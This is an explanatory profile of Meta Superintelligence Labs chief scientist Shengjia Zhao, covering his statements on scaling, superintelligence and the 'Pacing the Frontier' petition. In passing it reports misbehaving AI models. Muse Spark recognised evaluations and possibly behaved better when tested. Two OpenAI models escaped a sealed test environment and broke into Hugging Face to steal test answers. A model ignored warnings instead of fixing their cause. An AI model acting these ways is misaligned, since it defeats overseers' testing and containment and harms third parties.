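# Shengjia Zhao's public statements on scaling, superintelligence and AI safety

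## Who Shengjia Zhao is and which public words are Zhao's own

Shengjia Zhao is an AI researcher and the chief scientist of Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), the division that builds Meta's most capable AI models. Zhao joined Meta from OpenAI in mid-2025, after working there on ChatGPT, GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers.

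For someone in that position, Zhao has published very few words about where AI is going. Most of them are in a short post from July 2025 about taking the Meta job and a four-sentence comment from July 2026 about the risks of fast progress. Meta, its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and reporters have written much more about Zhao's work, and their words are easy to mistake for Zhao's.

### From Stanford to Meta

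Zhao earned a doctorate at Stanford and won awards including a Google Excellence Scholarship, according to NDTV's *From OpenAI To Meta*. Zhao's academic papers, several of which are widely cited according to VentureBeat, covered generative models, which produce new text or images, and fair representations, which encode data so that later decisions do not depend on traits such as race or sex.

Zhao joined OpenAI in 2022. Zhao helped build the first training pipeline for ChatGPT, core training methods for GPT-4 and the "o" series of reasoning models, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT and reasoning model expert becomes Chief Scientist at Meta’s Superintelligence Labs*. Zhao also worked on OpenAI's smaller models. These were large team efforts. OpenAI listed Zhao as one of more than 20 "foundational researchers" on o1, Wagner (2025) reported in *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group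 chief scientist*. Headlines that call Zhao a co-creator of ChatGPT or GPT-4 are fair as long as readers remember that many others could claim the same.

Gurman and Wagner (2025) reported in *Meta taps four OpenAI researchers for Superintelligence team* that Meta signed Zhao and three OpenAI colleagues on 27 June 2025. (An automated summary on NDTV's page says Zhao left OpenAI in 2023, which cannot be right.) By 30 June, Zuckerberg had reorganised all of Meta's AI work around the pursuit of superintelligence, as Goldman (2025) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*. On 25 July, Zuckerberg announced on Threads, Meta's social network, that Zhao would be chief scientist, and Zeff (2025) covered the announcement that day in *Meta names Shengjia Zhao as chief scientist of AI superintelligence unit*. Zuckerberg wrote that Zhao had co-founded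 the lab and "has been our lead scientist from day one", so the title formalised a role Zhao already had. He used "co-founded" loosely, since the lab is a division of Meta and Meta funds it.

### What the job covers

Zhao works under Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI organisation. Wang founded Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and became Meta's chief AI officer in June 2025, when Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale. That August, Wang divided the organisation into groups for research, training, products and infrastructure. Zhao leads the research group as chief scientist, and all the group leaders report to Wang, according to Goldman (2025) in *Meta wants to speed its race to ‘superintelligence’*.

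Reporters initially disagreed about who Zhao's boss was. The Decoder named Zuckerberg, while Wagner named Wang. Wang is more likely, because Goldman's account of the August structure matches Wagner's. According to VentureBeat, Zuckerberg announced that Zhao would lead the lab's scientific agenda alongside him and Wang, which may have caused the confusion. When Zhao became chief scientist, Yann LeCun held the same title at FAIR, Meta's older and separate research group.

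The division of labour has probably shifted since. Hale (2026) reported in *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents* that Meta made Dawn Song its vice president of AI research in June 2026, which added a second senior research title alongside Zhao's. More than 200 researchers report directly to Wang, according to the opening summary of Huxiu's *Meta首席AI官Alexandr Wang披露Muse内幕* (2026), the Chinese edition of an interview he gave in October 2026. If that is literally true, Zhao now sets a scientific direction for people Wang manages.

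Wang also does most of the talking. Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026) describes Zuckerberg's choice of Wang as a bet on a start-up founder over a veteran researcher, and the veteran researchers have mostly not explained the science themselves. Zuckerberg and Wang were the guests on *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), a conversation of more than two hours with the businessman John Collison, and 23 minutes of it covered how companies build frontier models.

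### The terms of art

*Scaling* means improving a model by using more computation, data or parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), with gains that developers can predict. A *scaling paradigm* is a particular way to use the extra computation. Zhao has worked on three of them.

In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of data. Anyone who has read a few hundred recipes can finish the sentence "preheat the oven to", and pretraining gives a model that kind of knowledge across nearly everything people have written. Pretraining dominated the field from 2018 to 2023. OpenAI increased the amount of pretraining a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025).

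*Reinforcement learning* comes afterwards. The model tries tasks, and the training process adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. A child learns to throw a ball into a basket in much the same way, by repeating the throws that went in, without anyone explaining the angle.

*Test-time compute* is computation that a model uses while it answers. Most people need a pencil and a minute to get 17 times 24 right, even though they learn no new arithmetic in that minute. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train its o1 model to make good use of the extra computation.

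Zhao's own writing also includes the terms *superintelligence* and *alignment*. Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, though usage varies. Wagner described MSL's goal as models that do tasks "as well as or better than humans", which is a lower bar. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, or hold good values.

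### Four kinds of evidence

An *own statement* consists of words published under Zhao's name alone. It is the best available evidence of what Zhao is willing to stand behind in public, but weaker evidence of private belief, because a senior employee has reasons to sound keen about the employer's plans. A cheerful post on the day of a promotion, for example, is weak evidence because anyone would write one. A warning about one's own industry deserves more weight, because the writer has something to lose by giving it.

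Zhao states on X that "All opinions my own", telling readers not to take the posts as Meta's position. This profile disclaimer applies only to X and does not remove the pressures of working for Meta. Zhao's July 2026 comment appears under the title "Chief Scientist, Meta AI", with no disclaimer. Others did add one, including Stephanie Chan of Google, who commented on the same occasion and wrote of signing "in a personal capacity".

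That occasion was a *signed statement*, a text that others wrote and Zhao signed. In "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, in case that becomes necessary. Fortune (2026) named Zhao among the signatories, who numbered more than 1,200 by the next day. Zhao's signature shows acceptance of the request but not the reasons for it. Those reasons can't be inferred from other signers' comments, which conflict with one another, as The Decoder pointed out. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would go better than a panicked one. John Schulman of Thinking Machines, another AI company, mainly wanted to establish that many people see a need for coordination.

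Zhao was among the small minority of signatories who explained themselves in a comment. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the public list on the day of publication and counted 1,134 signatories, 62 of them from Meta, and 70 comments. The wording of Zhao's comment comes from this copy, which a private individual made. But The Decoder's paraphrases of Sawyer, Schulman and a third signer closely match it, which is a reasonable check on its accuracy.

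An *attributed view* is one that an employer, a colleague or a reporter credits to Zhao without quoting Zhao. Zuckerberg's announcement, which credited Zhao with a "new scaling paradigm", belongs with these, as does the praise from Jim Fan, a former Stanford colleague now at the chipmaker Nvidia, who called Zhao one of the "brightest, humblest, and most passionate scientists". Both men may well be right, though Zuckerberg was writing during an expensive recruiting drive. Their remarks are evidence of Zhao's standing, not of what Zhao thinks about the future of AI.

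*Company text* is the hardest to handle. For example, on 8 April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from MSL, with a long technical post, *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026). Zhao directed the research behind the model, but Meta named no author and did not mention Zhao in either this post or the shorter newsroom version from the same day, also titled *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026). Both use "we" throughout.

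There is a decent argument that the technical post reflects Zhao's view. It describes research in detail that only the research staff could have supplied, and a chief scientist would probably have objected to a plainly false claim. But "we" in the post could mean the researchers, the separate training group, Wang, the communications staff or all of them, and Meta wrote the post to launch a product.

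The difficulty is greatest in the safety passage. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests AI models, found that Muse Spark recognised it was being evaluated more often than any other model Apollo had observed. A model that can spot a test may behave better in the test than in use, and Meta's own follow-up found early signs of this in a small subset of alignment tests. Meta then wrote, "We concluded this was not a blocking concern for release". Zhao may have argued for that conclusion, argued against it, or had no part in it. Quoting it as Zhao's opinion would invent a position on the question where Zhao's real position is of most interest. The post does support the smaller claim that Zhao led research at a company that reasoned this way in public. No objection from Zhao has turned up, but this is weak evidence of agreement because employees rarely object in public to their employer's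 product launches.

### The record so far

| Date | Item | Kind of evidence | Where the words come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Zhao's Threads post on becoming chief scientist | Own statement | VentureBeat |
| 25 July 2025 | Zuckerberg's Threads post announcing the appointment | Attributed view | Wagner; Zeff |
| 8 April 2026 | Technical post and newsroom text on Muse Spark | Company text | Meta |
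| 28 July 2026 | Signature on "Pacing the Frontier" | Signed statement | Fortune; akrolsmir |
| 28 July 2026 | Four-sentence comment beside the signature | Own statement | akrolsmir |
| Dates not established | Posts on X | Own statements | No text found |
| No date | Talks and interviews | Would be own statements | None found |

The last row rests on two web searches in English, one in Chinese and two searches of news coverage. None found a talk or an interview by Zhao. The top result was a February 2026 speech by Wang, Digital Watch's *Keynote-Alexandr Wang* (2026). Five searches can easily miss a podcast or a conference video, and these did not cover academic talks from Zhao's years at Stanford, when a doctoral student would normally have given several. Zhao may also have given talks while at OpenAI or Meta that these searches did not find.

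Zhao's posts on X are the larger gap. One search found none of their text, but a third-party tally on Digg, a site that collects and ranks links, covers 67 of them. It lists models, evaluations, efficiency, hiring and calibration among the topics (calibration usually means how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy), and it has no category for safety. That is too little to conclude that Zhao does not post about safety, because a remark about testing a model for dangerous abilities could be filed under "evaluations", and Zhao may have written more than 67 posts. Someone would need to read the posts themselves to learn much about Zhao's views on risk.

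## What Zhao and Meta have said about scaling

The phrase most often attached to Zhao's name is "new scaling paradigm", which comes from Zhao's employers. In the Threads announcement of 25 July 2025, Zuckerberg credited Zhao with "several breakthroughs including a new scaling paradigm", as quoted by Verdict. Wang used almost the same phrase on X that day, writing that Zhao "most recently pioneered" the paradigm, according to the blog uppdates4you (2025). The blog's version of Zuckerberg's post differs from the one other outlets printed, so its quotation from Wang may also be inexact. Both remarks are the speakers' own opinions, and neither man named the paradigm.

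### What the phrase probably means

Zuckerberg most likely meant Zhao's work on o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI previewed in September 2024, as The American Bazaar guessed.

Writing out steps helps a model solve problems, just as it helps people. To multiply 17 by 24, for example, a model can work out 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, then add them to get 408. These written steps are called a *chain of thought*, and earlier models could already produce short ones. OpenAI trained o1 to reason this way with large-scale reinforcement learning (RL), according to the *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024).

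Suppose the model gets a problem right in 12 of 100 attempts. Training then makes the reasoning in those 12 more likely and the reasoning in the other 88 less likely. After many rounds on many problems, habits that tend to lead to right answers, such as checking a result or abandoning a dead end, become common without anyone having to write out the reasoning by hand.

Developers can then use extra computation in two new ways, by running more RL or by letting the model think longer about each answer. Accuracy rises roughly with the logarithm of the computation used for either, so each further gain of the same size takes more computation than the last. For example, if each doubling of thinking time added five percentage points (an invented figure), going from 40% to 60% would take four doublings, or 16 times the computation.

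According to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, OpenAI called this the "reasoning paradigm" and the older approach the "pre-training paradigm". So the word "paradigm" was already in use for this work when Zuckerberg wrote.

Zhao's record fits too, since Zhao is one of the 21 "foundational contributors" on OpenAI's list of people who worked on o1. The smaller OpenAI models that Zhao co-created included the "mini" versions of 4.1 and o3, according to GDN Online. (Verdict dropped the word "mini", which makes the credit sound larger.)

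The mini models matter here because an earlier one, o1-mini, showed how much RL could add without a bigger model. OpenAI (2024) trained o1-mini with the same high-computation RL process as o1 and sold it for 80% less than o1-preview, the early version of the full model. In *OpenAI o1-mini*, the company gave these results:

| Model | AIME (school mathematics competition) | Codeforces rating (programming contests) | MMLU (broad knowledge) |
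|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 74.4% | 1673 | 92.3% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 1258 | 90.8% |
| o1-mini | 70.0% | 1650 | 85.2% |

o1-mini scored close to o1 in mathematics and programming and well above o1-preview, but it had less factual knowledge. RL had not replaced the knowledge a larger model gains in pretraining. OpenAI had also weighted o1-mini's pretraining towards science and mathematics, so its scores were not due to RL alone.

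This is partly a guess, since Zuckerberg could have meant a method for making small models strong, or something OpenAI never published. "Pioneered" is also a generous word for any one person's role. OpenAI named seven people as leaders of the o1 research, and Zhao was not one of them. Meta went on to hire at least three of the other foundational contributors, Trapit Bansal, Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung. If the new paradigm is o1, they have the same claim to it as Zhao.

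### Zhao's own posts

Zhao's own account of this work would settle the question, but searches found no text of any post by Zhao about o1-mini in September 2024 or the Muse models in 2026. The Digg tally of topics suggests that such posts exist but doesn't show what Zhao claimed.

Zhao's July 2025 post on taking the Meta job, which VentureBeat reproduced, does not mention scaling, computation or any method of training.

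Zhao's colleagues did speak publicly about o1. In a post that Willison (2024) copied on launch day, Jason Wei called o1-mini "the most surprising research result I've seen in the past year". He also wrote that he could not "spill the secret". Noam Brown, another foundational contributor, discussed o1 at length on a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital. Their explanations can't be attributed to Zhao, even though he did the same work.

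### Meta's three axes

Meta has described its position on scaling in much more detail. In the technical post that accompanied Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, Meta wrote that a model's capabilities "should scale predictably and efficiently", and tracked this for pretraining, RL and test-time reasoning. The last two are the methods behind o1. Meta had released no reasoning model when Zhao became chief scientist, as The Decoder noted at the time, so this part of its work was new to the company.

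Meta spent nine months rebuilding its pretraining methods, changing the model's architecture, optimisation procedure and choice of data. To measure the improvement, its researchers trained a series of small models and fitted a *scaling law*, a curve that relates computation to performance. Meta reported that the new method could reach the same performance with "over an order of magnitude less compute" than Llama 4 Maverick, its model from April 2025.

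Suppose the old method takes 100 days on a given set of chips to reach some level of performance. With a tenfold saving, the new method reaches it in 10. Alternatively, Meta could run the chips for the full 100 days and get a model that would have taken the old method 1,000 days.

That second model is better, but its error is not ten times lower. Pretraining error often follows a power law, error = a × C^(−b), where C is computation and a and b are constants fitted to the data. If b is 0.05, ten times the effective computation multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is an 11% cut. Small cuts in error can still bring large gains on practical tasks, which is why companies pay for them.

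Meta's figure rests on a curve from small models, and the saving holds at full size only if the old and new curves stay the same distance apart as computation grows. Meta did not publish a comparison of Muse Spark's predicted and actual performance, which would have been the best test of "predictably". Llama 4 is also a weak baseline, since developers complained of its poor performance in real use. Meta added that Muse Spark is more efficient than "the leading base models available for comparison", but this excludes the base models behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's flagships, which those companies do not release.

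For reinforcement learning, Meta measured computation in training steps and tracked two scores on the training tasks. *Pass@1* is the share of tasks the model solves in one attempt, and *pass@16* is the share it solves at least once in 16 attempts. If the model has a 10% chance of solving each task on any attempt, and the attempts are independent, its expected pass@1 is 10% and its expected pass@16 is about 81%.

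A known problem with RL is that it can make a model repeat one approach, so that it becomes more reliable on problems it could already solve but loses the variety it needs to solve others. Pass@1 would then rise while pass@16 stalled or fell. Meta reported that both rose linearly with the logarithm of training steps, and concluded that the model had become more reliable without losing diversity. Accuracy also rose smoothly on tasks that Meta had kept out of training. This result is more important, because a model can improve on its training tasks by learning their quirks.

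A straight line of this kind can't go on forever, because no model scores above 100%. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted a curve that levels off instead:

gain = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C is the RL computation used so far, C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how sharply the curve rises. This curve let them predict the results of runs of about 100,000 GPU-hours (hours on a single AI chip) from earlier parts of training.

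They also found that different training recipes have different ceilings, and that longer training cannot take a recipe past its ceiling. Some choices, such as the formula that scores the model's attempts, raise the ceiling, while others, such as the order of the training tasks, mostly change how fast the model approaches it. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* called this the first clear piece of work in the area, so predictable RL was still a new idea when Meta claimed it six months later. These findings make Meta's smooth lines believable, but a smooth line early in training does not show how high the ceiling is, and Meta did not estimate one for Muse Spark.

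**Test-time reasoning.** Longer thinking makes each use of the model more expensive, and Meta wants to serve billions of people. Its researchers therefore rewarded correct answers during RL but subtracted a penalty for thinking time. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point but loses 0.1 for every thousand tokens (word fragments) of reasoning. It would then score 0.5 after 5,000 tokens and 0.8 after 2,000.

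During training, the model first improved on some tests, including AIME, by thinking longer. The penalty then pushed it to solve the same problems with far fewer tokens, which Meta called "thought compression". After that, its reasoning grew longer again and its results improved further.

Meta's other method is to run several copies of the model in parallel and have them work together, which uses more total computation but keeps the user waiting no longer than a single copy would. In this "Contemplating mode", Muse Spark scored 58% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, and 38% on FrontierScience Research, a test of scientific research problems. *Life After Llama*, a commentary from DeepLearning.AI, compared Contemplating mode to a similar feature of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and suggested that more companies were scaling this way "rather than training ever-larger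 single models". Meta has since both scaled with parallel copies and trained larger single models.

### How the Muse models have fared

In April 2026, Meta was following a steady scaling trend but was still behind its rivals. It had delayed the model from March because the model did worse than rival models on internal tests of reasoning, coding and writing, according to a New York Times report that Understanding AI (2026) summarised. The first reviews were mostly positive, though expectations were low after Llama 4. Meta acknowledged gaps in coding and in long autonomous tasks.

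Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026) were harsher in *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*, written in July for SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies AI and the chip industry. They found that Muse Spark had trailed DeepSeek v4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, two Chinese models that anyone can download and that came out around the same time, on most benchmarks. By that measure Meta had arguably gone backwards, since Llama 3 had led the open models of its day. This seems at odds with the tenfold saving but does not contradict it, because Meta compared its pretraining with its own previous effort, while SemiAnalysis compared finished products.

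SemiAnalysis was still optimistic about Meta, arguing that what matters is "the slope, not the intercept". It based this view more on Meta's resources than on the curves in Meta's post. RL needs a huge supply of realistic tasks at the right difficulty, and Meta had assigned about 3,000 engineers to write them full time. SemiAnalysis also projected that Meta would have more computing power for AI than either OpenAI or Anthropic by the end of 2026, though a good part of it would go to recommendations and advertising.

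The later releases give some idea of the slope:

- **Muse Spark 1.1 (July 2026).** Kan and colleagues tested it before release and put it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, for general agent work. They noticed that it tended to ignore warnings instead of fixing the cause, and did not move any of their own work to it. It also trailed the flagship models of Anthropic and OpenAI on a coding leaderboard that Fortune (2026) cited.
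- **Muse Spark 1.3 (September 2026).** Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) reported gains in coding, in following long instructions and in recognising what the model does not know. Meta held back its highest reasoning setting until it had finished more safety testing.
- **Muse Wonder (October 2026).** Meta called this series "the next step on our scaling ladder" and claimed leading results for personal and professional agents. A week later the Chinese technology site Leiphone reported a backlash over the model's 3D work, a weakness that Meta acknowledged, although Meta had used a 3D kitchen game to show the model off. Leiphone also noted that the comparisons between models had used different supporting software, which makes them less reliable.

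Meta also reported a new scaling result with Muse Wonder. Its researchers compared Muse Spark 1.3 with Muse Wonder Full, the larger release, at several levels of thinking time, and plotted scores on the kinds of task they had trained for against scores on other kinds. Both models did better on unfamiliar tasks when they thought for longer. But at the same score on familiar tasks, Muse Wonder Full did better on unfamiliar ones. Meta attributed this to Muse Wonder Full's larger and stronger base model.

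That fits the 2024 results for o1-mini, a small model with strong RL that did very well in its specialities and less well outside them. But the two models Meta compared differ in more than size, and Meta chose which tasks counted as unfamiliar. A cleaner experiment would apply the same RL training to several base models of different sizes.

### What can be ascribed to Zhao

Zhao deserves some credit for o1, and so for showing that RL and longer thinking give developers new ways to scale. As chief scientist, Zhao is also partly responsible for the research behind the Muse models, including its weaknesses. The tenfold figure, the three axes and the explanation of Muse Wonder's results are Meta's claims, not Zhao's.

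Zhao probably agrees with most of the technical content, since he helped to invent two of the three axes. It is less certain that he agrees with the title of Meta's April post, "Scaling Towards Personal Superintelligence". A researcher can believe that more computation will keep improving these models and still doubt that it will lead to superintelligence.

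## What Zhao has said about superintelligence and its risks

Zhao has made two known statements about superintelligence. In July 2025, Zhao was looking forward to building it. By July 2026, Zhao thought the leading companies were "very close" to it and expected "unprecedented" risks to follow.

### The July 2025 post

On 25 July 2025 Zhao posted the same three sentences on Threads and X, as LatestLY's *Mark Zuckerberg Appoints Former OpenAI Researcher Shengjia Zhao* (2025) showed. The first and last only express enthusiasm for the new job ("Let's build!"). In the second, Zhao looked forward to "building asi and aligning it to empower people".

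Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta Superintelligence Labs, described the aim as "building asi" (artificial superintelligence), without conditions or a date. The phrase implies that Zhao thinks superintelligence is possible and worth trying to build, as would be expected of someone in that job. It doesn't indicate when Zhao thinks superintelligence will arrive.

With the words "aligning it", Zhao treats alignment as part of the same job as building superintelligence. Zhao presumably thinks a superintelligence would not be aligned by default, since otherwise there would be no alignment work to do. Zhao also gives the task to the team that builds the system and doesn't mention regulators or a separate safety group. The sentence mentions building first, which in such a short post is no evidence that Zhao meant to build first and align later.

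The stated purpose, "to empower people", is close to Meta's own language. Five days later, Zuckerberg set out the company's aims in a public letter, *Personal Superintelligence*. He wanted everyone to have a personal superintelligence that knows them well and helps them reach their goals. He contrasted this with the approach of unnamed rivals, who he said would use superintelligence centrally to automate all valuable work, leaving humanity to "live on a dole of its output".

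Zhao's post appeared before Zuckerberg's letter, so he can't have been repeating it, though people at Meta may already have been talking this way in private. Unlike the much longer letter, Zhao's post mentioned alignment. On safety, Zuckerberg wrote only that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns", and that Meta would be rigorous about reducing the risks and careful about which models to open source.

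Zhao did not explain what alignment would mean in practice. A landlord and a tenant arguing over a deposit, for example, might each have a superintelligent agent. If alignment means serving the user, each agent would argue for its user as hard as it could. If it means having good values, the tenant's agent would refuse to forge a receipt even if the tenant asked for one. If it means keeping humanity as a whole in charge, both agents could behave impeccably in the dispute and still fail to be aligned, for instance if people everywhere began to let their agents write the housing laws because nobody could follow the arguments any more.

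All of these readings fit Zhao's post, because "people" could mean individual users or humanity. But because the post says "empower", a superintelligence that looked after everyone well but made all the decisions itself would not be aligned in Zhao's sense.

In Zuckerberg's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, from 10 August 2026, Meta defined alignment as "helping each person achieve their goals, not ours", within legal and safety limits. He wrote it a year after Zhao's post, so it can't establish what Zhao meant.

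### The argument of "Pacing the Frontier"

Zhao's second statement is a comment on "Pacing the Frontier", a text that other people wrote. The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped organise it, according to The Decoder. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The text contains a complete argument in two paragraphs and a request.

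The statement starts from the possibility that AI companies will soon automate AI research, which the signatories say the leading companies "believe they could be close" to doing. There was some evidence for this by then. Anthropic had disclosed in June that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, Axios reported. One of OpenAI's models had helped tune the chips it ran on, and one of its changes made text generation over 20% faster, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). These figures show partial automation, since research also involves choosing what to try and judging the results.

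AI capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. Suppose a company takes 12 months to develop a generation of its model, and each generation doubles the speed of the research behind the next (both figures are invented). The generations then take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and the total never exceeds 24 months, however many generations follow. But if four of the original 12 months go on training runs and chip deliveries that AI can't speed up, only the other eight shrink, and no generation ever takes less than four months. Such limits are a large part of why the signatories call the size of the effect "hard to predict".

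Control of AI models was already failing in some cases. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described widespread alarm about this inside the companies. Hugging Face contained the intrusion on its own, and the models were not improving themselves, so the episode is better evidence of weak containment today than of a runaway process.

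If capabilities outran control, society might need more time, and the signatories argue that no company or country can secure it alone because of "intense competitive pressure". *We Should Slow Down* (2026), a blog post by a supporter who missed the chance to sign, adds that the companies also have debts to pay and valuations to justify.

The last premise is that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone at once. Governments would have to agree on what to limit and then check that nobody was cheating. The signatories did not specify any tools, but some early research exists. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed to one finding in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, found that anyone can reproduce a model's internal calculations exactly if the company reports enough detail.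 An inspector could rerun a sample of the work a company had declared and check whether the results matched. This would not uncover chips the company had kept secret.

The signatories therefore make one request, that the US government "support an international effort" to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. They do not ask anyone to pause or slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". Some want to go further. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a comment on the statement's website that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". The request suits both groups because people can agree to develop these tools without agreeing on when to use them.

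### Who signed

According to akrolsmir, there were 1,134 signatories on the first day, 28 July 2026, of whom 267 were anonymous. The signatories included 533 employees of Anthropic, 330 of OpenAI, 191 of Google and 62 of Meta. The total had reached 1,224 when thezvi wrote the next day, and Willison gave a figure of 1,324 in early August.

Meta's share of the first-day list was therefore about 5%. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies. But Meta's Zuckerberg criticised rival companies on the day it was published for discourse "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Semafor treated this as disagreement with the petition. He disagreed at least with its tone, but his main target was the idea of restricting superintelligence to a few institutions, which the signatories had not proposed.

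Anthropic researchers who signed were agreeing with their chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had also signed. Zhao risked more by signing, so his signature is better evidence of a real concern. But Dawn Song, Meta's vice president of AI research, and Summer Yue, its director of alignment and risk, also signed, so it was not an act of rebellion.

### Zhao's comment, sentence by sentence

Zhao added four sentences of explanation. They appear on the statement's website, so akrolsmir's private copy is no longer the only source for the wording. According to a note on the site, which Zhao did not write, all the commenters speak in a personal capacity and not necessarily for their companies.

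Zhao commented that "AI is progressing at a rate that our society might not be ready for," a judgement made cautious by "might." He does not say what society is unready for, which could be lost jobs, cyberattacks, laws that are out of date before they pass, or something worse. He identifies the speed of progress as the problem, which fits the petition, but his comment does not mention slowing down.

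Zhao says frontier labs are "very close to AI that can exceed even the best people", and adds "on almost every metric of intelligence". This forecast is the boldest part of the comment. It goes beyond the petition, which is about automating one kind of work, and nearly matches the usual definition of superintelligence, although Zhao does not use the word.

How bold the prediction is depends on what Zhao meant by "metric". Zhao may have been predicting only high test scores, or superintelligence itself. A model could beat the best people on almost every test of intelligence and still be worse than they are at running a laboratory for a year, where nobody sets the questions. The narrower prediction is much easier to believe, but Zhao's alarm in the next sentence makes more sense with the broader one, because high test scores alone would not endanger anyone.

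Zhao's position gives the forecast some weight, but less than the job title suggests. By July 2026 Zhao had been away from OpenAI for a year and Meta's models were behind those of the leading companies, so Zhao was partly judging rivals from outside. A result in mathematics has since given the forecast some support. Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude in November 2026 to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which many people had considered the hardest open problem in mathematics. Giella wrote that the work was still unchecked, but the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain software for checking proofs by computer, certified it that month in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge guided Claude through the proof, so the result does not show that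 AI can outdo the best people unaided.

**"This will lead to unprecedented social and safety risks."** This is also a forecast, but without the earlier "might". Zhao is predicting risks, though the sentence is easy to misread as a prediction of disaster. A new motorway is certain to create a risk of crashes, even if nobody knows whether one will happen next week. "Unprecedented" is a strong word. Taken literally, it means that the dangers of AI exceed those of nuclear weapons, though people often use it to mean only that something is new.

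Zhao recommends that developers be "driven by responsibility and thoughtfulness" as the way "to ensure a positive future". The recommendation is about how to develop AI, and takes for granted that someone will. Hardly anyone would disagree with it, because it doesn't specify what a company should do or avoid. A developer who delayed a release for six months and one who added a page to a safety report could both claim to have followed it.

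Zhao doesn't explain how the risks would lead to harm and gives no probability or date. "Very close" could mean six months or three years. Zhao also makes no commitment, personally or on behalf of Meta. Lack of space doesn't fully explain these omissions. Zhao's comment is 63 words long, and in a comment of about the same length Gao names a mechanism (AI that builds better AI until progress runs away) and a remedy. Alexandr Wang, Zhao's boss, named the same mechanism in November, when he wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". Zhao may agree with both men, but someone mainly worried about unemployment and fraud could also have written Zhao's comment.

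### Can Zhao consistently build superintelligence and warn about it?

Zhao's statements from 2025 and 2026 are logically consistent. In 2025 Zhao wanted to build superintelligence and align it, which already implied some risk, since a harmless technology wouldn't need to be aligned. In 2026 Zhao thought that something very like superintelligence was near and dangerous, and that people should develop it responsibly. The tone changed a great deal, but the position may not have changed.

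Whether building superintelligence is consistent with Zhao's views on its risks depends on beliefs that Zhao has not published. Someone who expects great danger could reasonably keep building it if they thought other companies would do so anyway, their own presence made the result safer, or the benefits were worth the risk. Building it would be much harder to justify for someone who thought alignment would probably fail, and Zhao has never put a probability on that.

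Critics of the petition objected more to the signatories' conduct than to their logic. The Next Web reported that Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop." The signatories answer with the competition premise, which Axios compared to the prisoner's dilemma. In the table below, two companies each choose whether to slow down or race. The numbers are invented, higher is better, and company A's result comes first.

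| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A gains one point by racing (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer to slow down and get 3 each. A company that stopped alone would get 0 and would not stop the race.

A government can change this by punishing companies that race. A company gains 1 point by racing, so a 2-point penalty would make both slow down. But this works only if inspectors catch racing companies more than half the time, since otherwise the expected penalty is no more than 1 point. That is why the petition asks for technical tools as well as rules, and why a signatory can keep racing today and sincerely want someone to stop the race.

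This is a good reply to Sinofsky, but it doesn't excuse everything. Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, so a company can slow down alone, at least briefly. Companies can also move staff from capabilities work to safety work, which thezvi thinks would serve their own interests. John Schulman, whose comment appears beside Zhao's, wanted the companies to start designing coordination mechanisms before the government got involved.

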